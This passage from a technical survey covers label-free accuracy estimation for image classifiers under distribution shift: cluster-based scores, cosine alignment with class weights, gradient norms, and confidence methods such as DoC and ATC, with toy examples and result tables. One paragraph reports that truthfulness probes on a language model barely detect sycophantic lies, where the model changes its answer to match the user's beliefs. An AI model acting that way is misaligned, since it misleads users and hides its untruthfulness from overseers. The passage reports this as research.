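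On CIFAR-100-C, ProjNorm erred differently from the five other methods that Yu and colleagues tested, four of which use classifiers' outputs. After a linear fit to the true error, the residuals of those five methods had correlations of at least 0.65 with one another, but between −0.19 and 0.05 with ProjNorm's.

The table gives the R² that Xie and colleagues report, averaged over their three networks. Entropy here measures how evenly the softmax probabilities spread over the classes.

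| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.874 | 0.864 | 0.847 |
| Average entropy of predictions | 0.930 | 0.915 | 0.650 |
| ProjNorm | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.972 |
| Dispersion Score | 0.972 | 0.962 | 0.970 |

The Dispersion Score leads on CIFAR-10-C, ProjNorm leads on CIFAR-100-C, and the two are nearly tied on TinyImageNet-C. The paper's text gives a wider lead on CIFAR-10-C, 0.953 against 0.873, but those figures come from a separate experiment with imbalanced classes. The difference in running time is much clearer. The Dispersion Score took about 11 seconds per test set on average, while ProjNorm took over 300 seconds, with times ranging from three minutes for ResNet-18 to about ten minutes for the widest network.

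The Dispersion Score's advantage over confidence-based methods depends on the dataset. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, Garg and colleagues' ATC ranked the test sets just as well, with rank correlations of 0.991 and 0.988 against 0.990 and 0.988 for the Dispersion Score. The Dispersion Score's relation to error was closer to linear there, which helps when a linear fit is used to convert the score into an error percentage. On TinyImageNet-C, ATC's R² was between 0.64 and 0.75, depending on the network, while the Dispersion Score's was never below 0.96.

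All these R² values come from lines fitted to the same corrupted sets, so they do not measure the error on a new kind of shift.

### Which parts of the calculation matter

Neural collapse suggests that tight clusters should be as good a sign as distant ones, since in a collapsed network the features of each class gather at one point. To test this, Xie and colleagues defined a compactness score from the squared distance between each of the M feature vectors and the centroid of its own cluster:

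C = −log[(sum of ‖z_i − μ_j‖² over all inputs i, where j is the predicted class of i) / (M − K)].

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, compactness had almost no relation to the error, possibly because a corruption can pull all features towards the overall mean. This shrinks distances both within and between clusters, so compactness rises while the classes become harder to tell apart.

Standard measures of cluster quality combine the distances within and between clusters in a ratio. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a study of safety classifiers whose input features drift, uses two of them, the silhouette and the Fisher ratio. It defines the silhouette of a point as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the point's mean distance to other points of its own class and b is its mean distance to points of the nearest other class. The Fisher ratio divides the squared distance between two class means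 by the sum of the average variances within the classes. Neither measure changes when all features double in length, and the toy points have a silhouette of 1 both before and after the halving. The ratios therefore avoid the scale problem, but they also depend on the spread within clusters, which was uninformative in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

Distance to a centroid also only modestly predicts individual errors. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared five ways of deciding which predictions to trust, including confidence, entropy, distance to the predicted class's centroid, and combinations of these. The scores based on confidence did best. The study covers one training run on one dataset.

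Xie and colleagues found that using true labels instead of pseudo-labels did not improve results on corrupted images, even though pseudo-labels contain errors. With true labels, the average R² was 0.970 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.950 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.956 on TinyImageNet-C, each slightly lower than with pseudo-labels. They suggest that the network still extracts enough information from most corrupted images to keep images of the same class together.

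Replacing the pseudo-labels with clusters from k-means made the score worse, and the effect grew with the number of classes. K-means divides points into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. It does not use the classifier's decision boundaries, so one cluster can contain points from two predicted classes. However, it works without a linear head, so it can also assess feature extractors not yet trained to classify.

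### Uneven classes and small samples

The cluster sizes m_j in the formula matter most when some classes are rare. Xie and colleagues built versions of the CIFAR test sets with an imbalance rate of 100, in which a few classes supply most of the images, and tried to predict the accuracy that the network would have with equally common classes. Removing the size weights lowered R² considerably:

| Test sets and network | With size weights | Without size weights |
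|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 0.959 | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-50 | 0.968 | 0.748 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-18 | 0.941 | 0.595 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-50 | 0.956 | 0.395 |

Sampling noise may explain the weighting by cluster size, m_j. The squared distance between the centroid of m_j points with total variance s² and its true position is about s²/m_j on average. Without weights, a cluster of five points therefore contributes 200 times as much noise as a cluster of 1,000. Multiplying by m_j makes the contribution about s² for clusters of any size.

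Even with the weights, the score still depends on the class proportions. If 28 of the 30 toy points belong to class 1 and one belongs to each of the other two classes, the overall mean moves close to the centroid of class 1 and the score falls from 5.48 to 3.82, even though every prediction is still correct. All the test sets in the imbalance experiment had the same imbalance rate, so the fitted line could account for this effect. In this example, a line fitted on balanced sets would underestimate accuracy on the imbalanced set.

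The score still correlated strongly with accuracy when the test sets contained only five of CIFAR-10-C's ten classes. Its R², averaged over two networks, was 0.942, compared with 0.845 for ATC, 0.813 for ProjNorm and 0.800 for the Fréchet distance. Again, the same classes were absent from every test set.

The score also has the practical advantage of working on small test sets. On CIFAR-10-C it still tracked error well with only 50 images per test set, while ProjNorm deteriorated sharply. Fine-tuning needs more data than averaging does, and Yu and colleagues report that ProjNorm's R² on CIFAR-100-C fell from 0.942 with 1,000 images to 0.466 with 100. Fifty images is an average of five per class in CIFAR-10, but TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so 50 images would leave at least 150 clusters empty. The result may therefore not carry over to problems with many classes.

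### Natural shifts and adversarial examples

Corruptions such as noise and blur tend to push clusters together, which suits a score that measures how well they separate. Xie and colleagues also tested natural shifts, normalising the features and using three collections in which images of the same kinds of object come from different sources. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The Dispersion Score's average R² was 0.855 on PACS, 0.836 on Office-31 and 0.853 on Office-Home. These values are clearly lower than on corruptions, but ProjNorm's fell much further, to between 0.13 and 0.30.

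The closest competitor on these collections was rotation prediction, which estimates a network's accuracy from how well it recognises the angle of rotated images. Its R² was lower than the Dispersion Score's on all three, though only slightly on PACS. But it ranked the datasets better on PACS, with a rank correlation of 0.907 against 0.883, and on Office-Home, with 0.944 against 0.869. Office-31 has only three image sources, which give six source-target pairs, so one or two unusual pairs can change its correlations substantially.

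Adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them, reverse the relation between separation and accuracy. Xie and colleagues fitted a line relating score to error on CIFAR-10-C, then used it to predict error on CIFAR-10 test images under attacks ranging from very weak to strong. The mean squared error of the predictions was 1.359 for the Dispersion Score, 0.847 for ProjNorm, and 0.892 to 0.933 for three methods based on confidence or entropy.

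If the error rates are fractions between 0 and 1, a mean squared error of 1.359 corresponds to a typical gap of about 117 percentage points between predicted and actual error rates. The gap can be that large only because the fitted line extends below an error rate of zero. The attacks moved images into the wrong clusters and pushed the clusters further apart, so the score rose while accuracy fell sharply.

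With true labels and normalised features, the mean squared error fell to 0.483, which still means a typical gap of about 70 percentage points between predicted and actual accuracy. Knowing the labels helps against attacks, though it made no difference on corruptions. When an attacked image lies deep inside the wrong cluster, using its predicted class makes the clusters look more separated, while using its true class makes them look less separated. The other methods are also unreliable against attacks. In a similar test by Yu and colleagues, the strongest attack made all of the classifier's predictions wrong, but ProjNorm predicted an error of only 28.1% and the remaining methods gave values below zero.

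### Describing a whole dataset by its clusters

The Dispersion Score summarizes all the clusters in one number. Other methods keep a longer description of the clusters and use regression to find which parts of it predict accuracy. Most of their results are reported as root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between estimated and true accuracy. Like MAE, RMSE is in percentage points, but it gives more weight to large errors.

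The bag-of-prototypes method of Tu and colleagues, which the previous section introduced, describes a dataset by the share of its features nearest to each source cluster centre, or prototype. To compare a source histogram g with a target histogram h, they first average the two, a_j = (g_j + h_j)/2, and then compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = ½ [sum of g_j log(g_j/a_j)] + ½ [sum of h_j log(h_j/a_j)],

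where both sums run over all prototypes. It is 0 when the histograms are the same and log 2 = 0.69 when they have no prototype in common.

This divergence had rank correlations with accuracy above 0.98 in absolute value on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, with four networks for each. For CIFAR-10, the correlations stabilized once there were more than about 20 prototypes, twice the number of classes.

Tu and colleagues then trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10-C to estimate accuracy from the histogram itself. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar corruptions, its RMSE was 3.7 points with 100 prototypes. A comparable network that used the mean, covariance and Fréchet distance had an RMSE of 5.6 points. On two rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets with natural shifts, the estimates were off by less than 0.2 points. Several simpler methods were also within 0.6 points, so these two sets do little to distinguish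 good methods from mediocre ones.

A histogram of this kind can look the same whether the class proportions have changed or the accuracy has fallen. In the toy example with one prototype per class, moving all the points up by 6 puts them all nearest to the prototype of class 1, which gives a divergence of 0.32 and an accuracy of 33%. A target set containing only unshifted points from class 1 has the same histogram and divergence, but an accuracy of 100%.

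Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation*, divide both the source and the target features into as many clusters as there are classes. They then compute the Fréchet distance between the two sets of cluster centres and fit it to accuracy on a meta-set. Their entry took second place in a 2023 competition on accuracy estimation, with an RMSE of 6.9 points against 10.7 for the best baseline. This is weak evidence for the clustering step, because the entry combined several estimators and discarded outliers among them. Used alone on the validation data with the competition's meta-set, the clustering method had an RMSE of 6.8, worse than the 5.0 of the ordinary Fréchet distance. With a newly generated meta-set of the same kind, the clustering method did better, at 6.9 against 7.3, so these results give little reason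 to prefer either method.

A richer description appears in *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* by Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021). It joins three parts:

- a histogram of the values in each feature dimension
- the centres of as many clusters as there are classes
- a sample of feature vectors that lie far apart from one another, which shows how far the dataset extends

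For CIFAR-10, this comes to about 140 numbers per feature dimension. A neural network trained on 800 transformed copies of the test set estimates accuracy from these numbers. Removing the cluster centres increased the RMSE on validation sets by 0.20 points, more than removing either of the other parts. The best number of clusters was close to the number of classes.

The full description beat the Fréchet distance on every group of test sets, though often by a small margin. On 20 collections of photographs from Flickr, its RMSE was 7.0 points, compared with 7.7 for the Fréchet distance and 7.4 for average confidence. The error differed much more between artificial and real shifts than between methods. On 30 sets with artificial transformations absent from the meta-set, the same description had an RMSE of 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that these sets were easier because the meta-set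 was also artificial, and even unfamiliar transformations somewhat resembled those in training.

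## Measuring how closely features point along the class weights

The Dispersion Score uses the class weights only to assign each input to a cluster. If every feature vector of the toy classifier rotates by 40 degrees about the origin, the clusters stay as far apart as before and the score remains 5.48. But the rotation has moved the points two-thirds of the way to the nearest decision boundary, which was 60 degrees away. The angle between a feature vector and the class weights does change under such a rotation, and it can be measured without labels or source data because both vectors come from the deployed network.

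### What length and direction contribute to a logit

The logit of class k is

ℓ_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k + b_k.

The feature length ‖z‖ is the same for every class. If the biases are equal, lengthening the feature vector multiplies all the gaps between logits by the same factor, so the confidence rises but the prediction does not change. If the biases differ, they mostly determine the prediction when the feature vector is very short, so shrinking it can change the prediction. The weight length ‖w_k‖ favours some classes over others regardless of the input. Only the cosine depends on both the input and the class.

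Softmax probabilities depend only on gaps between logits. For two classes with equal biases and weights of equal length ‖w‖, the gap is

ℓ_j − ℓ_k = ‖w‖ ‖z‖ (cos θ_j − cos θ_k).

Confidence therefore mixes length and direction, and a drop in confidence can come from either.

Neural collapse, the regular arrangement of features and class weights late in training, makes the cosine especially informative. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) considers a network trained to collapse on equally common classes, using cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers) and a penalty on large weights. Its class weights all have the same length and its biases do not affect the comparison between classes, so the network predicts the class with the largest cosine, and the feature's length affects only the confidence.

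The condition about equally common classes matters, because many real training sets contain rare ones. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) derives the cosine between features and their own class weight for an idealised network in which half the classes are frequent and half are rare. Within each group the cosine is the same for all classes, and equals

cos θ = (1 − 1/K) / (‖w‖ ‖z‖).

The correct class has a logit of 1 − 1/K in both groups, but the vector lengths can differ, which makes the cosines differ too. A lower cosine for a rare class may therefore be normal for that network. Comparing target alignment with source alignment separately for each class avoids mistaking this lower cosine for a shift.

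### Equal confidence from different shifts

Halving the length of every feature vector lowers the toy classifier's confidence to 0.91, and so does turning every vector by 40 degrees at full length. Halving changes the logits of a class 1 point to (2, −1, −1), so the confidence is e² / (e² + 2e⁻¹) = 7.39 / 8.12 = 0.91. Turning gives logits of 4 × cos 40° = 3.06, 4 × cos 80° = 0.69 and 4 × cos 160° = −3.76, so the confidence is 21.42 / 23.44 = 0.91. The table lists these two changes with some of the earlier ones. The cosine is between each feature vector and the weight vector of its predicted class, averaged over all thirty points.

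| Change to all thirty points | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean cosine | Dispersion Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.995 | 1 | 5.48 |
| Move halfway to the origin | 100% | 0.91 | 1 | 4.09 |
| Turn by 40 degrees | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 | 5.48 |
| Move up by 3 | 100% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 5.48 |
| Move up by 6 | 33% | 0.97 | 0.84 | −∞ |
| Turn by 120 degrees | 0% | 0.995 | 1 | 5.48 |

The halving and the 40-degree turn give the same confidence but affect different geometric measures. Halving lowers the Dispersion Score and leaves the cosine at 1, while the turn lowers the cosine and leaves the dispersion unchanged. If the shift got worse, another 20 degrees would bring every turned point to a decision boundary, whereas the halved points could turn by 60 degrees before reaching one. Accuracy is 100% in both cases, so the lower cosine shows a narrower margin rather than an error.

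The cosine also fails in the last two rows. After the move up by 6, the points of classes 2 and 3 lie fairly closely along the wrong weight, and the mean cosine is 0.84, higher than after the harmless move by 3. After the 120-degree turn, every point lies exactly along a wrong weight. A high cosine therefore does not show that a feature vector lies with the right class, although a low one can show that it lies between classes.

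### Shifts that all inputs share

A raw cosine can also fall even when the predictions haven't changed. If all features shift by the same vector, at right angles to every class weight, the logits stay the same, but the feature vectors get longer, so every cosine shrinks. For example, a feature vector of length 4 that points exactly along its class weight has length 5 after a perpendicular shift of 3, and its cosine drops from 1 to 0.8.

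Real corruptions seem to contain a large shift of this kind. Murphy and colleagues ran 50,000 ImageNet images, with and without heavy Gaussian noise, through ViT-Base, a common image transformer. The cosine between an image's clean and noisy features averaged −0.44, so the noisy features pointed more away from the clean ones than towards them. Yet *MORPHEUS* (Danilowski, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ViT-Base correctly classified 55.3% of images with this corruption.

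Most of the change in direction came from a displacement common to all images. When Murphy and colleagues subtracted this average displacement from the noisy features, the cosine rose to 0.51. Also subtracting each class's remaining average displacement raised it only to 0.64. Both corrections require the clean images, and the class correction also requires labels. Subtracting the mean of the noisy features needs neither clean images nor labels, and it gave a cosine of 0.49, almost as high as subtracting the average displacement.

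NEO uses this last correction for test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network to unlabelled data while it is in use. After one batch of 64 images, it raised the accuracy of ViT-Base on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%. This gain is small compared with the large change in cosine, which suggests that much of the common displacement had little effect on predictions.

Anyone estimating accuracy from alignment has to choose between subtracting the target mean and subtracting the source mean. Subtracting the target mean removes the whole common shift, including any part that harms the deployed classifier. In the toy example, subtracting it after the move up by 6 restores a cosine of 1 for every point, but the deployed classifier, which subtracts nothing, is still right on only 33% of them. Subtracting the source mean keeps the shift visible but requires a statistic from the source data.

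### Angles as a test for foreign inputs

Most published methods that use the angle between features and class weights have a different purpose from accuracy estimation. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, use it to detect foreign inputs, meaning inputs that belong to none of the classes in training. With μ_G for the mean of all training features and μ_c for that of class c, neural collapse implies that, for a training input with predicted class c,

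z − μ_G → λ w_c, where λ = ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ / ‖w_c‖.

Their detector scores a new input by

‖w_c‖ cos(w_c, z − μ_G) + α ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature values and α sets how much length counts. Low scores indicate foreign inputs. Liu and Qin use the angle instead of the distance to λw_c because λ is hard to estimate in a network that has not fully collapsed. The factor ‖w_c‖ makes the test more lenient for classes with long weights, which tend to have larger decision regions.

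The length term detects foreign inputs whose features lie near the origin. Training spreads the class means apart, which requires long feature vectors, but nothing in training pushes the features of unfamiliar classes outwards. The detector did not need full collapse to work when Liu and Qin tested it on a ResNet-18 after 50 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the foreign inputs. Given a random pair of one familiar and one foreign image, it scored the familiar image higher 94.4% of the time, compared with 91.3% for confidence.

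This detector does not estimate accuracy, because it classifies a blurred image of a cat as familiar if the image's features lie along the weight for "dog", even though the prediction is wrong. Measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest that such cases are common when images are corrupted, since the features of misclassified images lay fairly close to a wrong class weight.

Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, filter out foreign inputs before adapting a network. They use the class weights in place of the source class means, so they need no source data, and score each input by one minus its cosine with the nearest class weight. They then split each batch's scores into two groups at the cut-off that minimises the variation within the groups. This produces two groups even when a batch has no foreign inputs, so the share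 of inputs above the cut-off would be a poor estimate of the error rate.

*Angular Visual Hardness* (2019) proposed an angle-based score for how hard an input is to classify and tested whether it agrees with human selection frequency, a measure of how hard people find an image. *Leveraging Angular Information Between Feature and Classifier for Long-tailed Learning* (2022) reports that this score correlates with accuracy on data with many rare classes. It attributes the correlation to class weights acting as prototypes, with inputs close to a prototype being easier to classify.

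Few methods use these angles to estimate accuracy on a whole unlabelled dataset. Garg and colleagues' thresholding method could in principle use the cosine in place of confidence, counting an input as correct if its cosine exceeds a cut-off set on source data. This would go wrong in the toy example, where moving the points up by 6 leaves all the wrong predictions with a cosine of 0.76, close to the 0.77 of the correctly classified points that turned by 40 degrees.

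### Evidence that alignment affects accuracy

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they changed the alignment and observed the effect on accuracy. They adapted a ViT-B/16 to the most heavily corrupted ImageNet-C images by training it to move each feature vector towards the weights of its most plausible classes and away from those of the other classes. With no other training objective, average accuracy over 15 corruptions rose from 38.9% to 53.2%.

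Chen and colleagues chose plausible classes for each image by ranking them on a combination of softmax probability and angular distance, which worked better than using the predicted class alone. Pulling a misclassified image towards its predicted class reinforces the error and raises the measured alignment, so a network adapted this way could look well aligned without being accurate.

A comparison in Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *COSMO*, shows that separate clusters are not enough for high accuracy. COSMO adapts an image classifier to unlabelled target data with help from a model trained on images and text. Li and colleagues compared six versions of a classifier that had learned 65 kinds of object from artistic images and then had to recognise them in clip art. They computed a separation ratio J from the normalised features f and the class centroids μ_k:

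J = (average of 1 − cos(μ_k, μ_l) over pairs of classes) / (average of 1 − cos(f, μ_k) within classes).

A higher J means that the classes lie further apart relative to their spread.

| Classifier | Separation ratio J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.60 | 43.6% |
| SHOT | 2.70 | 55.0% |
| DIFO | 4.02 | 69.9% |
| ProDe | 3.34 | 72.8% |
| COSMO without one component | 3.41 | 75.9% |
| COSMO | 3.44 | 76.4% |

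DIFO, an earlier adaptation method, produced the best-separated clusters but was 6.5 points less accurate than COSMO. Li and colleagues suggest that its clusters may be imperfectly aligned with the classifier's decision regions. This fits the toy example, in which a rotation preserves all separation, but they did not measure the angles between the features and the class weights. The ratio uses true labels, so errors in the pseudo-labels cannot explain the mismatch between separation and accuracy.

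J and accuracy rank all of the six except DIFO in the same order, and the rank correlation over all six is still 0.66. The comparison covers one transfer task and one training run, and it compares differently adapted networks rather than one network on many datasets. It supports the narrower conclusion that a separation measure can pick the wrong model.

MORPHEUS, by Danilowski and colleagues, comes closer to an accuracy estimate. Before test-time adaptation, it predicts how accurate a network will be afterwards. It computes five measures of neural collapse from the unadapted network's features, using pseudo-labels in place of true labels. One is the distance between class means and class weights. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then uses the measures to predict the network's accuracy under each of nine adaptation methods.

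Averaged over those nine methods, predictions from the collapse measures had an R² of 0.68 and an MAE of 2.9 points, compared with 0.19 and 5.3 points for predictions from the average entropy of the softmax outputs. The collapse measures predicted accuracy best for Tent, an adaptation method that makes outputs more confident, with an R² of 0.84. Their predictions tended to be less reliable where the true accuracy was low.

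The better predictions did not lead to better choices between adaptation methods. On ImageNet-C, choosing by the collapse measures gave an average accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 65.1% when choosing by entropy and 65.2% when always using SPA, the best single method. A predictor can have small errors overall and still rank methods incorrectly when their accuracies are close.

MORPHEUS also needs labelled data from other shifts to train the random forest, much as AutoEval needs a meta-set. The forest's results show that geometry contained information about later accuracy that average entropy did not. But because the forest combines all five measures, it is unclear how much the alignment between class means and weights contributed.

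### The gradient of the last layer

A different way to combine the features with the softmax output is to ask how strongly the target data would change the class weights in one training step. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, use the size of this change as a score, GdScore, which should rise as accuracy falls. The calculation has four steps:

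1. Run the target inputs through the network.
2. Give each input its predicted class as a label if the confidence exceeds 0.5, and otherwise a class drawn at random.
3. Compute the average cross-entropy loss with these labels, and run one backward pass to obtain its gradient with respect to the class weights.
4. Take the norm of this gradient.

For an input with label c, the loss is −log p_c = −ℓ_c + log(exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_K)). Its derivative with respect to the logit ℓ_k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. The derivative of ℓ_k with respect to w_k is z, so the gradient for the weight of class k is

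g_k = (p_k − y_k) z.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each class's weights is the feature vector multiplied by the gap between the softmax output and the label for that class. If the predicted class is used as the label, these gaps are all close to zero for a confident prediction and larger for an uncertain one.

In the toy classifier, every confidence is above 0.5, so every point receives its predicted class as its label. The Euclidean norm of the average gradient is 0.02 without a shift, 0.16 after halving the features, and 0.34 after turning them by 40 degrees. Unlike confidence, the norm distinguishes the last two cases, mainly because the turned feature vectors are twice as long as the halved ones. But confidently wrong predictions produce hardly any gradient, so the norm is only 0.17 after the move up by 6, where accuracy is 33%, and 0.02 after the 120-degree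 turn, where accuracy is 0%.

#### Why the gradient should grow with error

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues offer two theorems about the gradient that the true labels would give. Let L(W) be the average target loss of a linear head with weights W, and let ‖v‖_r = (|v_1|^r + |v_2|^r + …)^(1/r). For two heads W and W′, and any r and s of at least 1 with 1/r + 1/s = 1,

|L(W′) − L(W)| ≤ max(‖∇L(W)‖_r, ‖∇L(W′)‖_r) × ‖W′ − W‖_s.

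The proof uses the convexity of cross-entropy in the class weights, which means its graph never drops below a tangent. The inequality limits how much the loss can differ between two heads, but not the loss itself. If the classes overlap, the best possible head has a gradient of zero and still makes errors.

The other theorem bounds the gradient by the average over target inputs of

(1 − p_true) ‖z‖_r,

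where p_true is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A large gradient therefore means that many inputs have a low probability for the correct class, or that the features are long. The published proof counts only the part of the gradient that belongs to the labelled class. Including the other classes raises the bound by a factor of at most 2, which leaves the argument intact.

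The argument from these theorems to the score is weaker. The theorems concern true labels, while GdScore uses predicted and random ones. They also require r to be at least 1, but the experiments use r = 0.3. A separate remark covers values of r below 1, but it relates the gradient to the change in the size of the weights, not to the error.

Random labels are meant to represent the errors the model probably makes on uncertain inputs. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues argue that fitting such inputs requires a large change in the weights. This is true of many individual inputs, but the score averages the gradients before taking the norm, and gradients can cancel. Over many draws, each class is drawn with frequency 1/K, so an uncertain input contributes (p_k − 1/K)z on average. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.4, the factor for the predicted class is 0.3. Using the predicted class as the label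 gives a factor of −0.6, which is twice as large in magnitude.

GradNorm, an earlier detector, also uses the gradient given by the expression with 1/K, but it treats a *small* gradient as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution. Random labels can therefore reduce the average gradient from uncertain inputs instead of increasing it. The case for using GdScore on whole datasets has to rest on experiments.

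#### Which choices matter in practice

On CIFAR-10-C, GdScore had an average R² of 0.970, practically the same as the Dispersion Score's 0.972. The labelling rule made little difference on this dataset. For a ResNet-18, R² was 0.963 when all inputs were given their predicted labels and 0.972 when inputs with confidence below 0.5 were given random labels instead.

The rule mattered much more under the natural shifts of Office-31. R² was 0.495 with predicted labels only. With a threshold, it was highest at 0.4 (0.685), slightly lower at 0.5 (0.667), and only 0.114 at 0.8. These figures are unstable because they come from only six source-target pairs, but they show that a poor threshold can make the score a poor predictor of accuracy. Finding a better threshold for a particular shift would require labelled target data.

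Large gaps between confidence and accuracy help explain the difference between the two collections. For a ResNet-18, the average gap was 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 points under the strongest change of brightness. For a network trained on Office-31's digital-camera photographs, it was 44 points on the webcam pictures. The labelling rule relies on errors mostly having low confidence, which is doubtful when the gap is this large.

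The gradient of the last layer alone gave as good a score as the gradient of the whole network. In a separate test on CIFAR-10-C, the R² was 0.986 for the last layer, 0.983 for all layers and 0.880 for the first block of layers. Training for more than one pass over the target data made the score worse. GdScore needs neither source data nor repeated fine-tuning, and it took up to 80% less time than ProjNorm.

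### Weighting the cosine by the data

The ordinary cosine weights every direction in feature space equally, including directions in which the data hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in a study of language models, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones, then tested whether a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another.

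Probes on the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world and facts within a work of fiction. But they mostly failed on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to match what the user believes. Their AUROC on these lies, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was about 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

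To explain this pattern, Ying and colleagues compared the weight vector w_A of a probe trained on one domain with the weight vector w_B of a probe trained on the test domain. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the test activations, their weighted cosine is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

Suppose w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1), and the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is 0, while the weighted cosine is 0.99 / 1.01 = 0.98. The weighted cosine is high because the probes differ only along the second axis, which hardly affects their outputs.

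Across pairs of domains, a linear fit predicting AUROC had an R² of 0.98 with the weighted cosine and 0.56 with the ordinary cosine. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably in fewer than 100, so differences between probes in the remaining dimensions were mostly noise. In simulations with five kinds of data distribution, R² was at least 0.95 for the weighted cosine but fell as low as 0.01 for the ordinary cosine.

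The formula also helps explain the high R². Its numerator is the covariance between the two probes' outputs on the test data, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two sets of outputs. Probes trained and tested on the same domain had an AUROC above 0.95, so agreement with a probe trained on the test domain is close to agreement with the true labels.

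The method cannot predict accuracy from unlabelled data alone. The covariance Σ requires only unlabelled activations, but w_B comes from a probe trained on labelled examples from the test domain, and anyone who has those examples can test the first probe on them directly.

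## Confidence measures computed from logits and softmax outputs

Confidence measures, unlike the weighted cosine, need no labelled target examples. They estimate accuracy from the classifier's logits or softmax probabilities for each target input, and some also use labelled source data to set a correction or a threshold. They take little compute, but they can only use information that remains in the classifier's outputs.

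### What logits and probabilities leave out

Changing a feature vector in a direction orthogonal to every class's weight vector leaves the logits unchanged, so an input unlike anything in the training data can still have ordinary logits. Softmax then discards any constant added to all the logits, and confidence keeps only the largest of the resulting probabilities.

Softmax also compresses large differences between logits. Changing the toy logits from (4, −2, −2) to (10, −5, −5) increases the top class's lead from 6 to 15, but raises its confidence of 0.995 by less than 0.005.

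The shared level is the least obvious of these losses. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) argue that it varies little. The loss gradient with respect to the logits has entries p_k − y_k, which sum to zero, so no training step pushes all the logits of an example up or down together. They conclude that logits stay in a narrow band around the hyperplane on which the shared level is constant. The argument has a gap because changes in the features during training can move the shared level even when the sum of the class weights stays fixed.

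The band can still contain useful information that softmax probabilities cannot reveal. For a ResNet-18 that distinguished two classes of bird, Liu and colleagues found that wrong predictions of one class lay mostly at the lower end of the band and wrong predictions of the other mostly at the upper end.

### Average confidence and difference of confidences

Let c_i be the model's confidence on target input i. Average confidence is the simplest estimate of accuracy:

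AC = (c_1 + … + c_M) / M.

It is exact if the model is calibrated on the target data, which means that for every p, a share p of the predictions with confidence p are right. Guillory and colleagues found that average confidence was usually higher than accuracy on shifted ImageNet data. They proposed the difference of confidences (DoC), which subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy:

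DoC estimate = source accuracy − (source AC − target AC).

This removes any overconfidence that is equally large on both datasets, but not overconfidence that the shift adds.

When a target set contains only some of the source classes, Guillory and colleagues take the largest probability among the shared classes and compute source confidence only on inputs from those classes. They also used the difference in average confidence between source and target as a score, and fitted a line from it to the drop in accuracy on artificial corruptions. On natural shifts, this fitted version's predictions had about 46% less error than those of the other methods they tested. A variant that used average entropy instead of average confidence also predicted accuracy better than the feature distances, but by a smaller margin.

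### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), by Garg and colleagues, replaces the average with a count:

1. Compute a confidence score for every held-out source input.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source inputs scoring above t equals the source accuracy.
3. Estimate target accuracy as the share of target inputs scoring above t.

The score can be the usual confidence or the negative entropy, p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K. Negative entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence, but their negative entropies are −0.67 and −0.95, so the first counts as more certain.

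On source data, some predictions above ATC's threshold are wrong and some below it are right, but these two groups are the same size, so the share of predictions above the threshold still equals the accuracy. ATC's estimate is accurate on target data when the two groups are also about the same size there.

### One example, three estimates

Suppose that a classifier is right on 80% of ten source inputs, and that its confidences are as follows.

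| Data | Confidences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.851 |
| Target | 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.82, 0.75, 0.68, 0.65, 0.60, 0.52, 0.45 | 0.725 |

Average confidence on the target inputs gives an accuracy estimate of 72.5%. On source data, the classifier's average confidence was 85.1%, which is 5.1 points above its accuracy of 80%. DoC subtracts this gap from 72.5% to give an estimate of 67.4%. ATC uses a threshold of 0.70, because eight of the ten source inputs score above it, matching the 80% source accuracy. Five of the ten target inputs score above the threshold, so the ATC estimate is 50%.

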